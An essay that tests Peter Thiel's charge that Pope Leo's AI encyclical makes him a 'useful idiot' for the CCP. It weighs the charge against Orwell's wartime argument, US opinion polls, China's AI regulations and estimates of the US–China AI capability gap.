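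Subsidiarity does not rule out higher authorities. Even Nehemiah had the Persian king's permission and timber from the royal forest. A school can't test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and no single country can settle the rules for autonomous weapons, so under subsidiarity those questions belong with higher authorities. How much central control the principle allows depends on which decisions people think the lower levels can make well. Someone who believes that most of the dangers of AI cross borders could accept subsidiarity completely and still want considerable central control.

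## Agent, unwitting agent and useful idiot

Leo asks for laws that the United States could pass without China, and Thiel thinks China would gain from them. But "working for the Chinese Communists" normally means more than doing something that benefits them. Thiel could have been making any of four accusations, some much harder to prove than others.

### Four different charges

An agent acts under someone else's direction. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 defines the idea fairly precisely, covering people who do political work in the United States at the order or request of a foreign government or party, or under its direction or control. A lobbyist who shares Beijing's views on tariffs is not its agent unless he acts on its behalf.

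An unwitting agent takes direction without knowing it. A foreign government might pay for his conferences through a front organisation or feed him forged documents, while he sincerely believes what he says.

"Useful idiot" was a Cold War insult for non-communists who, in the speaker's view, had fallen for communist propaganda. People often attribute the phrase to Lenin, but without evidence, and it appeared in a British periodical as early as 1864. In its strict sense it implies a manipulator, so it overlaps with "unwitting agent". People also use it loosely for anyone who naively helps a cause he would reject if he understood what he was doing. In that looser sense, the accusation is about the person's judgment and doesn't require any action by Beijing.

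The weakest charge is that China benefits from Leo's call for AI regulation. That could be true whatever his loyalties or intelligence, just as Brazilian soybean farmers can benefit from a drought in Iowa that they did nothing to cause.

| Charge | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The CCP directs Leo, and he knows it | Instructions, payments, or positions that change when Beijing's do |
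| Unwitting agent | The CCP steers Leo, and he doesn't know it | A Chinese operation to shape or promote the letter, and signs that it worked |
| Useful idiot, in the loose sense | Leo helps the CCP because he doesn't understand the effects of his letter | Proof of the effects, and proof that he overlooked them |
| China benefits | The CCP gains from the letter | Proof of the effects |

Someone could prove that Leo is an agent without showing that China gained anything, because an agent whose work fails is still an agent, but proving that he is a useful idiot requires showing that his actions helped China.

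The Holy See has dealings with Beijing, chiefly a 2018 agreement on appointing Catholic bishops in China. An investigator looking for evidence that Beijing directs Leo would probably start there, but an agreement on bishops doesn't show that Beijing directs what he says about AI. Thiel does not mention the agreement in the remarks that Constantin and Hale quote.

Similar positions are weak evidence too. The church historian Massimo Faggioli, in *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* (2026), notes that Xi Jinping called for global governance of AI at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. The day before, a group of Nobel laureates in Rome had signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons inspired by Leo's encyclical. The timing gives little reason to suspect coordination, because Xi was opening a meeting on AI governance and would have discussed the subject whatever the Pope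 had written.

### The Berlin interview

Thiel himself narrowed the charge in an interview on MD Meets, the podcast of Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer. The interview was released on 24 September 2026, and later that day Thiel received the Axel Springer Award in Berlin. According to TheWrap's *Peter Thiel, Who Secretly Bankrolled Gawker Lawsuit, to Receive Axel Springer Award*, the planned programme included a tribute from Bari Weiss, now the editor-in-chief of CBS News. Hale reports that several hundred people protested outside.

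Döpfner was interviewing a man his company was about to honour, so this was not a setting for hostile questions. Politico, which the company owns, reported the remarks first. But the interview is on video, so anyone can check Thiel's wording, which is impossible for his remarks at Aspen.

Thiel started from the same premise as in Aspen, that only Americans might listen to the Pope. "And so in effect", he said, the encyclical "was working for the Communist party". He said, "I'm not saying he was an agent of the communists", but added that Leo "was at least acting as a useful idiot for the CCP". He conceded, as Hale points out, that "maybe it was too harsh".

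Thiel explicitly declined to call Leo an agent. He said the encyclical, rather than the Pope, was "working for" the party, and qualified this with "in effect". Since a letter can't take orders, this is a claim about its consequences. "Useful idiot", however, describes Leo himself. "At least" leaves open the possibility that he is something worse, but Thiel offered no evidence for that.

Thiel probably wasn't alleging a Chinese operation either. In the same interview, according to Constantin, he blamed Americans, not Beijing, for the American backlash against AI. If he believed Chinese propaganda had fooled Leo, that would have been an obvious time to say so. The most likely reading is the loose one, that Leo means well and doesn't see whom he is helping.

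Constantin quotes the denial but also attributes CNN's phrase "Chinese communist agent" to Thiel himself. Her readers could easily conclude that in Berlin he backed away from what he had said in Aspen.

Even the loose charge requires Leo to have missed something, and there is some evidence that he didn't. His criticism of "a supposed political realism" suggests that he knows the argument against one-sided restraint and rejects it. He may be wrong to reject it, but that wouldn't mean he misunderstood it. Thiel's best answer is that Leo discusses rivalry mainly when writing about war and diplomacy, so Leo could have overlooked what domestic AI laws would do to the American position.

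### From "helps" to "works for"

Thiel argues that because the encyclical helps the CCP, it is in effect working for the CCP. If this inference is good, it should also hold with different names.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama models for anyone to download. In 2024 researchers with links to the Chinese military described a chatbot they had built on one of these models for military use, which Meta's terms prohibited. The benefit to China was probably small, but it had already happened, whereas Thiel is predicting what an encyclical might do. Few people would say that Meta was working for the Chinese army, and Thiel, as Facebook's first outside investor, would have particular reason to reject that conclusion.

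Anthropic is a harder case for Thiel because it took part in the launch of the encyclical, as Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia reported in *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (2026). If the encyclical works for the CCP, a company that helped launch it presumably does too, even though Thiel thinks Anthropic is winning the race for America. A company can help a rival in some ways and hurt it in others. This is a problem for Thiel's argument because he infers whose side the encyclical is on from one possible effect.

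The inference also applies to Thiel's own remarks. In Aspen he said that Western institutions had come to cause paralysis, and he spoke of an American company rigging the 2028 elections. Chinese state media have argued for years that American democracy doesn't work, and they could quote him in support. By his own reasoning, he was in effect working for the Chinese Communists when he made these remarks. He would presumably answer that he was warning his country about real dangers, and Leo can give the same answer.

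People can also ask who benefits from Thiel's religious views. Fortune (2026) observed that the Antichrist he describes, a kindly administrator who talks about safety and ethics, looks exactly like "the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". The resemblance is a good reason to read him carefully, but it doesn't show that he holds his beliefs because they suit his investments.

Thiel has no power to imprison Leo, but in an authoritarian state this way of thinking can send people to prison. Earlier in 2026 a Hong Kong court sentenced the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai to 20 years after convicting him of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and to publish seditious material. Prosecutors relied on his contacts with American politicians, so they alleged more than that his journalism had pleased Washington. But a government that treats anything useful to its rivals as work for them can treat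 most criticism as disloyalty.

A better test is whether the person would have done the same thing if the supposed employer gained nothing. A paid lobbyist would stop when the payments stopped. Leo would almost certainly have published *Magnifica Humanitas* even if China had no AI industry, since his complaints about monopoly, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons don't depend on China having one.

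### Orwell and the pacifists

George Orwell made a very similar accusation during the Second World War and later regretted it. He wrote in his *London Letter* (1942) for the American magazine Partisan Review that there was no real answer to the charge that pacifism was "objectively pro-Fascist". Three British writers objected, and the magazine printed their letters with his reply as *Pacifism and the War* (1942), by Savage, Woodcock and colleagues. D. S. Savage argued that fascism was not confined to any one nation and could just as easily come to Britain.

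Orwell (1942) used "objectively" to mean in effect, regardless of what the pacifists wanted. He argued that anyone who hampers one side's war effort automatically helps the other. He added that pacifist propaganda could only work in countries with some freedom of speech, and so it helped the totalitarian ones. Thiel made more or less the same argument about AI regulation in Berlin.

Savage pointed out that, by Orwell's reasoning, a German or Japanese pacifist would be "objectively pro-British", and Orwell replied that of course he would be. Orwell also recalled British people in India cynically admitting that Gandhi was very useful to the British government. By that reasoning, Gandhi was on Britain's side even though he spent decades trying to end British rule.

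Orwell also had a kind of evidence that Thiel has not offered. He wrote that the Germans were running a fake "freedom" radio station whose propaganda was indistinguishable from that of the Peace Pledge Union, a British pacifist organisation. This suggested that a foreign power was actively using the pacifists' message. The case for calling Leo an unwitting agent would be much stronger if someone found Chinese agencies covertly promoting his letter to Americans.

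The word "automatically" was also more reasonable in 1942, when Britain and Germany were fighting a war in which almost any loss for one was a gain for the other. The United States and China compete but also trade with each other, and both might gain from a rule that prevented a serious AI accident. The pacifists also wanted Britain to stop fighting, while Leo wants AI development to continue under law. So Thiel has to show that the encyclical would help China, whereas Orwell could nearly take for granted that pacifism helped Germany.

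In December 1944, in his column for the London weekly Tribune, Orwell attacked the "objectively" argument and admitted that he had used it himself more than once. He now thought it dishonest, and he also objected that ignoring motives makes people worse at predicting behaviour. He imagined a German agent approaching a pacifist who has access to military secrets. A pacifist who secretly favours the Nazis will sell the secrets, but one who is simply a pacifist won't. Anyone who had labelled them both "objectively pro-Fascist" would have no way to predict which one would sell.

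If Chinese diplomats asked Leo to stop criticising state control of people's lives, he would probably refuse, whereas an agent would probably agree. Leo has written that neither the individual nor the family "should be subsumed by the State". The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* quotes this line and presents the encyclical as an alternative to the CCP's way of governing technology. A reader who knew only Thiel's description of Leo would therefore be likely to predict his answer wrongly.

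Orwell also noticed that people who start by saying "objectively" usually end up repeating the accusation of deliberate treachery. He had partly done this himself in 1942, when he wrote that pacifists tended to become fascinated by Nazi power. After Aspen, some headline writers made the same shift by dropping "inadvertently" and keeping "agent". Thiel, to his credit, moved in the opposite direction in Berlin.

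### Faggioli's objection and the best reply

Faggioli saw this way of thinking in Thiel's Aspen remarks. "It's the mentality of us being in a war," he told the National Catholic Reporter, where "whoever is not working with us is working for the enemy". Orwell had defended almost exactly this view in 1942, quoting "he that is not with me is against me" from the Gospels.

Popes have previously disappointed people who think this way. Faggioli recalls *Pacem in Terris*, the encyclical on peace that John XXIII issued after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. It moved the Church away from acting as chaplain to the West against communism, and it dismayed many Western politicians, diplomats and theologians. John did not side with the communists by declining to side with the West.

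Faggioli is right that the words "working for" leave no room for someone who works for neither power. But he is criticizing Thiel's attitude, and Thiel could still be right about the effects. If the encyclical helped persuade Congress to pass a law that gave China a decisive military lead, Leo's good intentions would not make people in Taiwan any safer. Leo can hardly object to being judged by the effects of what he says, since he wants AI developers to answer for what their systems do. This is the best argument on Thiel's side, but although it supports the claim that China would benefit, it gives no reason to call Leo anyone's agent or useful idiot.

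Thiel's defenders can also say that he was exaggerating for effect. The theologian Martina Bär, in *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*, calls the line a "provocative statement". Daniel Rober of Sacred Heart University told the National Catholic Reporter that the Aspen remarks "seemed designed more to provoke than engage". Rober meant this as criticism, but it also partly excuses Thiel, because the line made a festival audience laugh and was not a formal accusation.

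The excuse is more plausible for Aspen than for Berlin. Even in July, Faggioli argued that the remark was neither isolated nor off-the-cuff, given what Thiel was publishing about popes and the Antichrist that month. By September Thiel had had twelve weeks to reconsider. He told Döpfner that Leo was not an agent and wondered aloud whether he was being too harsh, but still called Leo a useful idiot. That later statement is the best available guide to what Thiel thinks, and the charge fails unless the encyclical actually helps China.

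## Would the encyclical restrain Americans and not China?

Thiel has not laid out his argument formally, but his remarks in Aspen and Berlin amount to four steps:

1. Some Americans will heed the Pope.
2. The CCP will not.
3. So the encyclical slows only the American side.
4. Slowing the American side helps China.

The first two are predictions about Leo's audiences, and both are probably true. The third doesn't follow from them without more evidence, because people can heed a pope without slowing AI development, and a government can ignore him and still restrain its own AI companies. The fourth matters only if the third is true.

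### American opinion before and after the letter

Most Americans wanted stricter AI rules before Leo released the encyclical. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March. In it, 65% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

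Most Americans had also already rejected Thiel's worry. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to keep the United States ahead of China in technology, so it had little reason to slant the question towards regulation.

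In early April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter AI rules against the risk that China might take the lead. A majority chose stricter rules, as Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. Voters did care about competition with China, since a majority in the firm's 2025 survey had wanted to preserve the American lead.

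The encyclical came out on 25 May, and American opinion on the pace of AI hardly moved afterwards. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) recorded 71% on a similar question in early May and 65% in the week after the release. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a figure of 64% from a late September poll of 2,140 adults.

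These polls can't rule out an effect on Catholics. Catholics are about a fifth of American adults, so if Leo had persuaded an extra 10% of them, the national figure would have risen by only two points, which is less than the September poll's margin of error.

YouGov also tested some of Leo's ideas without telling respondents whose they were. 83% agreed with a line from the encyclical saying that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 61% agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they keep their capacity for relationships and love. Neither statement is about regulation. People who liked Leo and people who disliked him agreed with the statements at similar rates, which YouGov took as a sign that his ideas on AI are less polarizing than the rest of his papacy. The results don't show how people react when they know the ideas are the Pope's.

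Leo's name might well make a difference. Pew Research Center (2026) notes in its report on a survey of US Catholics that Donald Trump called Leo "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy" in April, after Leo spoke out against war. The survey found that 78% of US Catholics viewed Leo favourably and 12% unfavourably, though partisan polarization was growing (Religion News Service, *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds*, 2026). The letter also found admirers outside the Church. A meme account with more than three million followers captioned a video "Love my woke pope (I’m not even Catholic)", according to Fauria (2026).

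AI became a more urgent issue for Americans in 2026, but the timing doesn't suggest that the Pope was the main cause. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the progressive polling group Navigator Research asked people to name the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. AI was included by 7% in December 2025 and 11% in August, more than two months after the encyclical. The share then rose to 16% in September and 21% in October. If Leo had been the main cause, most of the increase should have come by August.

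### What *Laudato Si'* did to opinion on climate change

The evidence is better for an earlier encyclical, *Laudato Si'*, which Pope Francis published in June 2015. It presented action on climate change as a moral duty, and several research teams measured Americans' views before and after.

Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed the same 905 people in the spring and again in October, according to Commonweal, a Catholic magazine. Religion News Service (2015) reports that the share of American Catholics certain that global warming is happening rose from 31% to 44%. That is a large change in six months, but the panel probably included only about 200 Catholics, and the approaching Paris climate conference was also in the news. When the researchers asked Catholics directly, 6% said the Pope had influenced their views a lot, 6% some and 23% a little.

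Another survey found a smaller effect. The National Catholic Reporter noted at the time that 15% of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced that the planet is warming and that people need to act, while 3% said it had made them less convinced. The figures for Catholics were identical. But the political scientists Winter-Levy and Schonfeld found that churchgoing Catholics shifted significantly towards believing that humans cause climate change and that there is a moral duty to act, according to America Magazine, a Jesuit publication.

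*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* reported the least encouraging result for Francis, using nationally representative surveys with extra samples of Catholics. Among liberals, people who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than those who hadn't, but among conservatives they were less concerned. The surveys compared different people, and those who follow the news closely may hold more partisan views anyway. Still, the result fits the Annenberg Public Policy Center's conclusion that the letter did not rally broad support.

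These studies suggest that a pope can change some Americans' views, mainly those of practising Catholics and people already inclined to agree with him. It is less clear whether the change lasts. In June 2015 YouGov compared the immediate effect of Francis's message with that of a NASA report on global temperatures from that January, whose effect on opinion had soon faded. Changing policy is harder. Francis gave Trump a copy of *Laudato Si'* at the Vatican in May 2017, and about a week later Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

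Leo faces less resistance than Francis did. Before *Laudato Si'*, 62% of Catholic Democrats but only 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that humans were causing climate change, whereas majorities in both parties already want more AI regulation. But that also leaves Leo fewer people to persuade. By becoming the best-known advocate of AI regulation, he could even make it less popular among conservatives. American AI would then slow less than if he had not issued the encyclical.

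### Washington and the midterms

Before the encyclical, Trump's policy was to keep AI rules light. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order calling for federal regulation to override state laws and stating that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Heatherington, 2026). He later resisted calls for a slowdown because he thought China would gain from one (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), so he already agreed with Thiel on the main point.

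Catholic organisations quickly took the encyclical to Congress. On 2 June the Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about what it meant for AI policy (Desciak, 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*). On 17 June three Catholic theologians and Anthony Granado, an official of the US bishops' conference, briefed congressional staff on it at the Capitol, according to Boston College. In *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, Flores (2026) reports that Catholic policy experts said the encyclical was coming up in discussions of children's online safety and labour rules. Granado was one of those experts, and his job includes making the Church's case to lawmakers, so he is well informed but not neutral.

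Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was more doubtful. She told the National Catholic Reporter that she did not expect the encyclical to be "a driver for any sort of legislation", though she thought it could influence the wider conversation. *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, an article in the pro-Leo newsletter Letters from Leo, took the opposite view. Among other things, it described a Washington AI gala where an archbishop brought Leo's greetings to more than 400 guests, but a warm reception there is weak evidence of influence over policy.

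The clearest case of a politician acting on the encyclical is Ro Khanna, a California congressman whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. In August he co-led a bipartisan delegation to the Vatican and discussed the encyclical with Leo, according to his office's *Khanna Co-leads Delegation to Vatican, Discusses Ethical Framework for AI* (2026). He then wrote to the heads of eight technology companies asking how they would align their technology with it. Khanna is also the senior Democrat on the House committee that investigates the CCP, and his actions suggest he doesn't think the encyclical serves the party's interests.

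Even Khanna probably didn't get his views from Leo. In February, three months before the encyclical's release, he gave a talk at Stanford titled "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or the People?" The Pope gave him ethical language and an occasion to write to the companies, which is some influence but well short of a law.

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. AI's part in the result is disputed. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters rated the issue of AI and data centers as crucial or major when they chose a candidate (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories partly to growing anxiety about AI. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and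 ballot measures. The poll result could be consistent with Hashim's judgment, because many people who worry about AI would have voted for the same party anyway.

Voters decided against the industry in 40 of the 41 local data center measures that Gage counts across ten states. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Local opposition might slow American AI more than anything Leo has asked for, and residents near proposed sites had their own reasons to object, such as the cost of electricity.

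Campaign groups with a position on AI also spent $72.3 million on the election, by Gage's count. The largest network on the industry's side argues that regulation helps China, so voters heard an argument like Thiel's from a well-funded source. Groups favouring more safety or tighter control of the companies spent more than the industry's side, $44.4 million of the total. The first places to look for the causes of American AI regulation are this money, the data centers and the AI company leaders who, as Ortutay and Sanders report, were themselves calling for a slowdown.

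Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The morning after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats would have up to 56 senators and 261 representatives, so even if all of them voted to override, they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. The first premise is therefore true to the extent that some Americans are listening to Leo, but by December 2026 there was no sign that they had slowed anything because of him.

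### China's own AI rules

Thiel is almost certainly right that the CCP will not listen to the Pope, but his argument depends on whether Chinese AI companies face restraints, and they do. China began issuing binding rules on specific uses of AI well before *Magnifica Humanitas*.

| In force from | Subject | Some of the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register influential algorithms with the authorities and let users turn off personal recommendations |
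| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", including deepfakes | Label altered content and verify users' identities |
| August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion, and keep output in line with "core socialist values" |
| September 2025 | AI-generated content | Add visible labels and hidden markers to files |

Leo would welcome some of these duties, such as the requirements in the 2023 rules on generative AI that developers prevent discrimination and protect personal data. But the same rules prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power, and regulators expect companies to test whether their chatbots refuse forbidden questions. A Chinese model that avoids discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre is complying with AI regulation. Leo wants rules that protect people from concentrated power, but much of Chinese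 regulation shields the party from public challenge.

These rules still slow Chinese companies down and cost them money. A developer that has to test a chatbot for political errors before releasing it faces a restraint that its American competitors don't. But the 2023 measures exempt research and development that companies don't offer to the public, so they delay products more than the training of better models. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, that China concentrates on the safety of applications and "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the large general-purpose systems on which applications run.

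That distinction partly supports Thiel's argument. Releasing consumer chatbots more slowly would do little to hold China back in a contest over the most capable models or their military use. But the same distinction applies to American rules. If Congress responded to the encyclical with a law on chatbots for children, American companies could keep training more powerful models, just as Chinese companies do.

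### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

Seventeen days after Thiel spoke in Aspen, Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and parts of it resemble what Leo has been saying. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". He said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he wanted an early agreement on global rules, an important role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries.

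Xi did not mention the Pope, and his speech differs from the encyclical in ways that suit China. He called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese objection to American restrictions. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes the passage as criticism of Washington's curbs on sharing technology. Xi said nothing about the autonomous weapons that worry Leo. He also did not offer to slow down, and said he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability".

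He also announced that a new World AI Cooperation Organization had been set up in Shanghai, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese AI.

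The specialists disagree about how much of China's safety talk is sincere. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that this was the first time Xi was known to have specifically mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, and that he did so in public. But she doubts that China's leaders clearly share the worries of international safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Lu observes that Chinese officials gave low priority to the safety of the underlying models while Chinese companies lagged, and changed their tone as those companies approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

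Faggioli reports a similar division among influential Catholic observers, who also disagree about how effective the Vatican's approach to Xi's China has been. China's actions would be better evidence than Xi's speeches. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese developers can publish, which would restrain those developers whatever Xi's motives are. Thiel would have good reason to dismiss the speech if China refused outside checks on its most advanced systems, and Xi did not offer any such checks in Shanghai.

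Thiel could have taken the speech into account in the Berlin interview ten weeks later. He might have said that Xi was bluffing, or that Xi's enthusiasm for global rules proved they were a trap. Either argument would have been better than pointing out that the party ignores the Pope.

### The Vatican's standing in China

Leo has very little influence over the people who run China. The Holy See has no diplomatic relations with Beijing and is one of about a dozen governments that recognise Taiwan instead. China is usually estimated to have around ten million Catholics, less than 1% of its population. The CCP also forbids its members to practise a religion, so the Chinese leadership has no Catholic counterpart to JD Vance.

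The 2018 agreement on bishops was meant to heal a division between Catholics in the state-supervised church and those in an underground church loyal to Rome. The two governments have never published its text, but it gives the pope a say in choosing bishops whom the state will also recognise. They have renewed it several times, most recently in 2024 for four years. Even in this narrow area, Beijing has acted without the Vatican's consent. In 2023 it moved a bishop to Shanghai, and Pope Francis accepted the appointment about three months later.

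If Leo can't reliably choose the bishop of Shanghai, he won't be able to tell a laboratory there how to train its models. Critics can argue that the agreement gives Rome a reason to avoid offending Beijing, although Khanna's delegation discussed religious freedom in China with a senior Vatican diplomat.

### Who is to blame for uneven compliance?

Leo addressed his appeal to everyone, so his defenders can say that if Americans comply and the Chinese government doesn't, the fault is Beijing's. In August 1917 Benedict XV also appealed to both sides in a conflict, sending the governments fighting the First World War a peace proposal that included simultaneous and reciprocal disarmament. According to a familiar story, the French politician Georges Clemenceau called him the "Boche pope", using a rude word for Germans, and the German general Erich Ludendorff called him the French pope.

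But Benedict asked both sides to disarm together, while Leo asks for national AI laws without that condition. A speaker is also partly responsible for effects he can easily foresee. Suppose a doctor advised two rival boxers to stop training a week before their fight, knowing that only one of them ever took his advice. He couldn't defend himself by saying he had told them both the same thing.

This is the strongest part of Thiel's case. As Orwell said of pacifist propaganda, an appeal to conscience can work only where there is some freedom. The United States has churches, newspapers and legislatures that can defy the government, while China tightly controls its own, so almost any public call for restraint will put more pressure on Americans. Bär summarises Thiel's view more generally, as a complaint that democracies constrain themselves while authoritarian states press ahead. Thiel said only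 that there was "a chance" that Americans would listen, so he doesn't need to prove that Leo has already changed a law. The public mood and the new Congress make that chance better than it was in June.

Khanna's letters are a good example of the imbalance. All eight companies are American. He had no reason to expect an answer if he had asked DeepSeek or Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, how they planned to follow the Pope. Constantin reports that Thiel also expected the encyclical to encourage heavy rules among American allies, who have the same open institutions. (The European Union, however, had adopted its AI Act in 2024, the year before Leo became pope.)

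But more pressure on American companies would not necessarily slow them down. Khanna asked them how they would prevent mass unemployment and keep technology in the service of human beings, which they can answer without delaying a model. Rules on child safety and labour protections, the subjects Flores heard about on Capitol Hill, would mostly affect how companies sell and use AI. To slow American companies in the way Thiel fears, the encyclical would have to help pass a law that limits the development of advanced models, over the objections of a president who shares Thiel's view of China. The evidence supports a weaker version of the third premise, that the encyclical slightly increases the pressure on American companies but not on Chinese ones, which their own government already regulates.

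Thiel's reasoning would also count against many appeals that few people regret. Campaigners against torture have more success with democracies than with dictatorships, and a government that gives up torture may lose an advantage over one that doesn't. Most people still think the government should give it up, because they believe the rule is worth keeping even if a rival breaks it. The Change Research poll, taken seven weeks before Leo released his letter, suggests that a majority of American voters feel the same way about AI regulation.

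## Would slower American AI development help China?

Thiel's fourth premise is that slowing American AI development helps China. If two countries are racing and one slows down, the other gains on it, but how much China would gain depends on how far behind it is, what holds it back and which rules slow the United States. Thiel also assumes that whatever China gains, the United States loses, which is true only under certain conditions.

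### How far behind China is

Several estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In November the writer Dan Wang estimated in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months.

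In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used a technique from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high.

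On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model appeared to be only two months behind. CAISI settled on its tests before seeing any results, and some of them were not public, so developers had less opportunity to train for those.

Other figures suggest that the two countries are nearly level. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, but they scored 78% and 44% on rewriting programs in a different programming language.

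By December the gap had probably widened. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) (roughly, "Chinese Models Have All Dropped Out of the Top Ten. Has the US–China AI Gap Widened Again?") reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held every place in the top ten of Artificial Analysis, a widely used ranking. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and trailed the leader by 18 points. In January the gap was four points. Some of the increase comes from a new version of the test that gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. But in just over a month the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

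China's lag seems to be similar in hacking, which has military uses. In a British and American test in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Its successor, released in October, did much better, performing about as well as an Anthropic model from June, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In July, the institute estimated that downloadable models lagged by four to seven months, and it thinks this has broadly held.

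A seven-month lead matters, but the United States could lose it. The lead has grown and shrunk since 2023, which is evidence against the idea that whoever leads in AI will automatically stay ahead. That could change now that AI does more of the research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its model Claude rose from less than 1% to 26%. If better models speed up work on their successors, a lead of a few months could grow, and losing it would matter more.

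### What holds China back

Chinese developers' main shortage is computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, although it has changed the rules several times. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. The gap between individual companies can be larger. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

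Chinese companies found ways around the controls. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) lists smuggling Nvidia chips, renting them in data centers just outside China, and training models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). He writes that Washington and American AI companies moved to block all three in November, leaving China more dependent on Huawei chips. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) blames much the same pressures for a lag that could reach nine months.

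The controls also influenced what kind of AI China builds. According to the German broadcaster DW, Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, so they concentrated on open models built on "good enough" technology. Their models used to be much cheaper than American ones, but Huxiu reports that this advantage has almost gone. In the December tests, GLM-5.4, a Chinese model, cost $5.08 per task, while a higher-scoring OpenAI model cost $1.01.

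So the American lead depends on more than how fast American companies work. If Congress required more safety testing at home and also tightened the chip controls, the lead might stay about the same. Amodei wants roughly this combination. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills on chips. Leo would probably not welcome this combination, because he objects to the race that the chip controls are meant to help the United States win.

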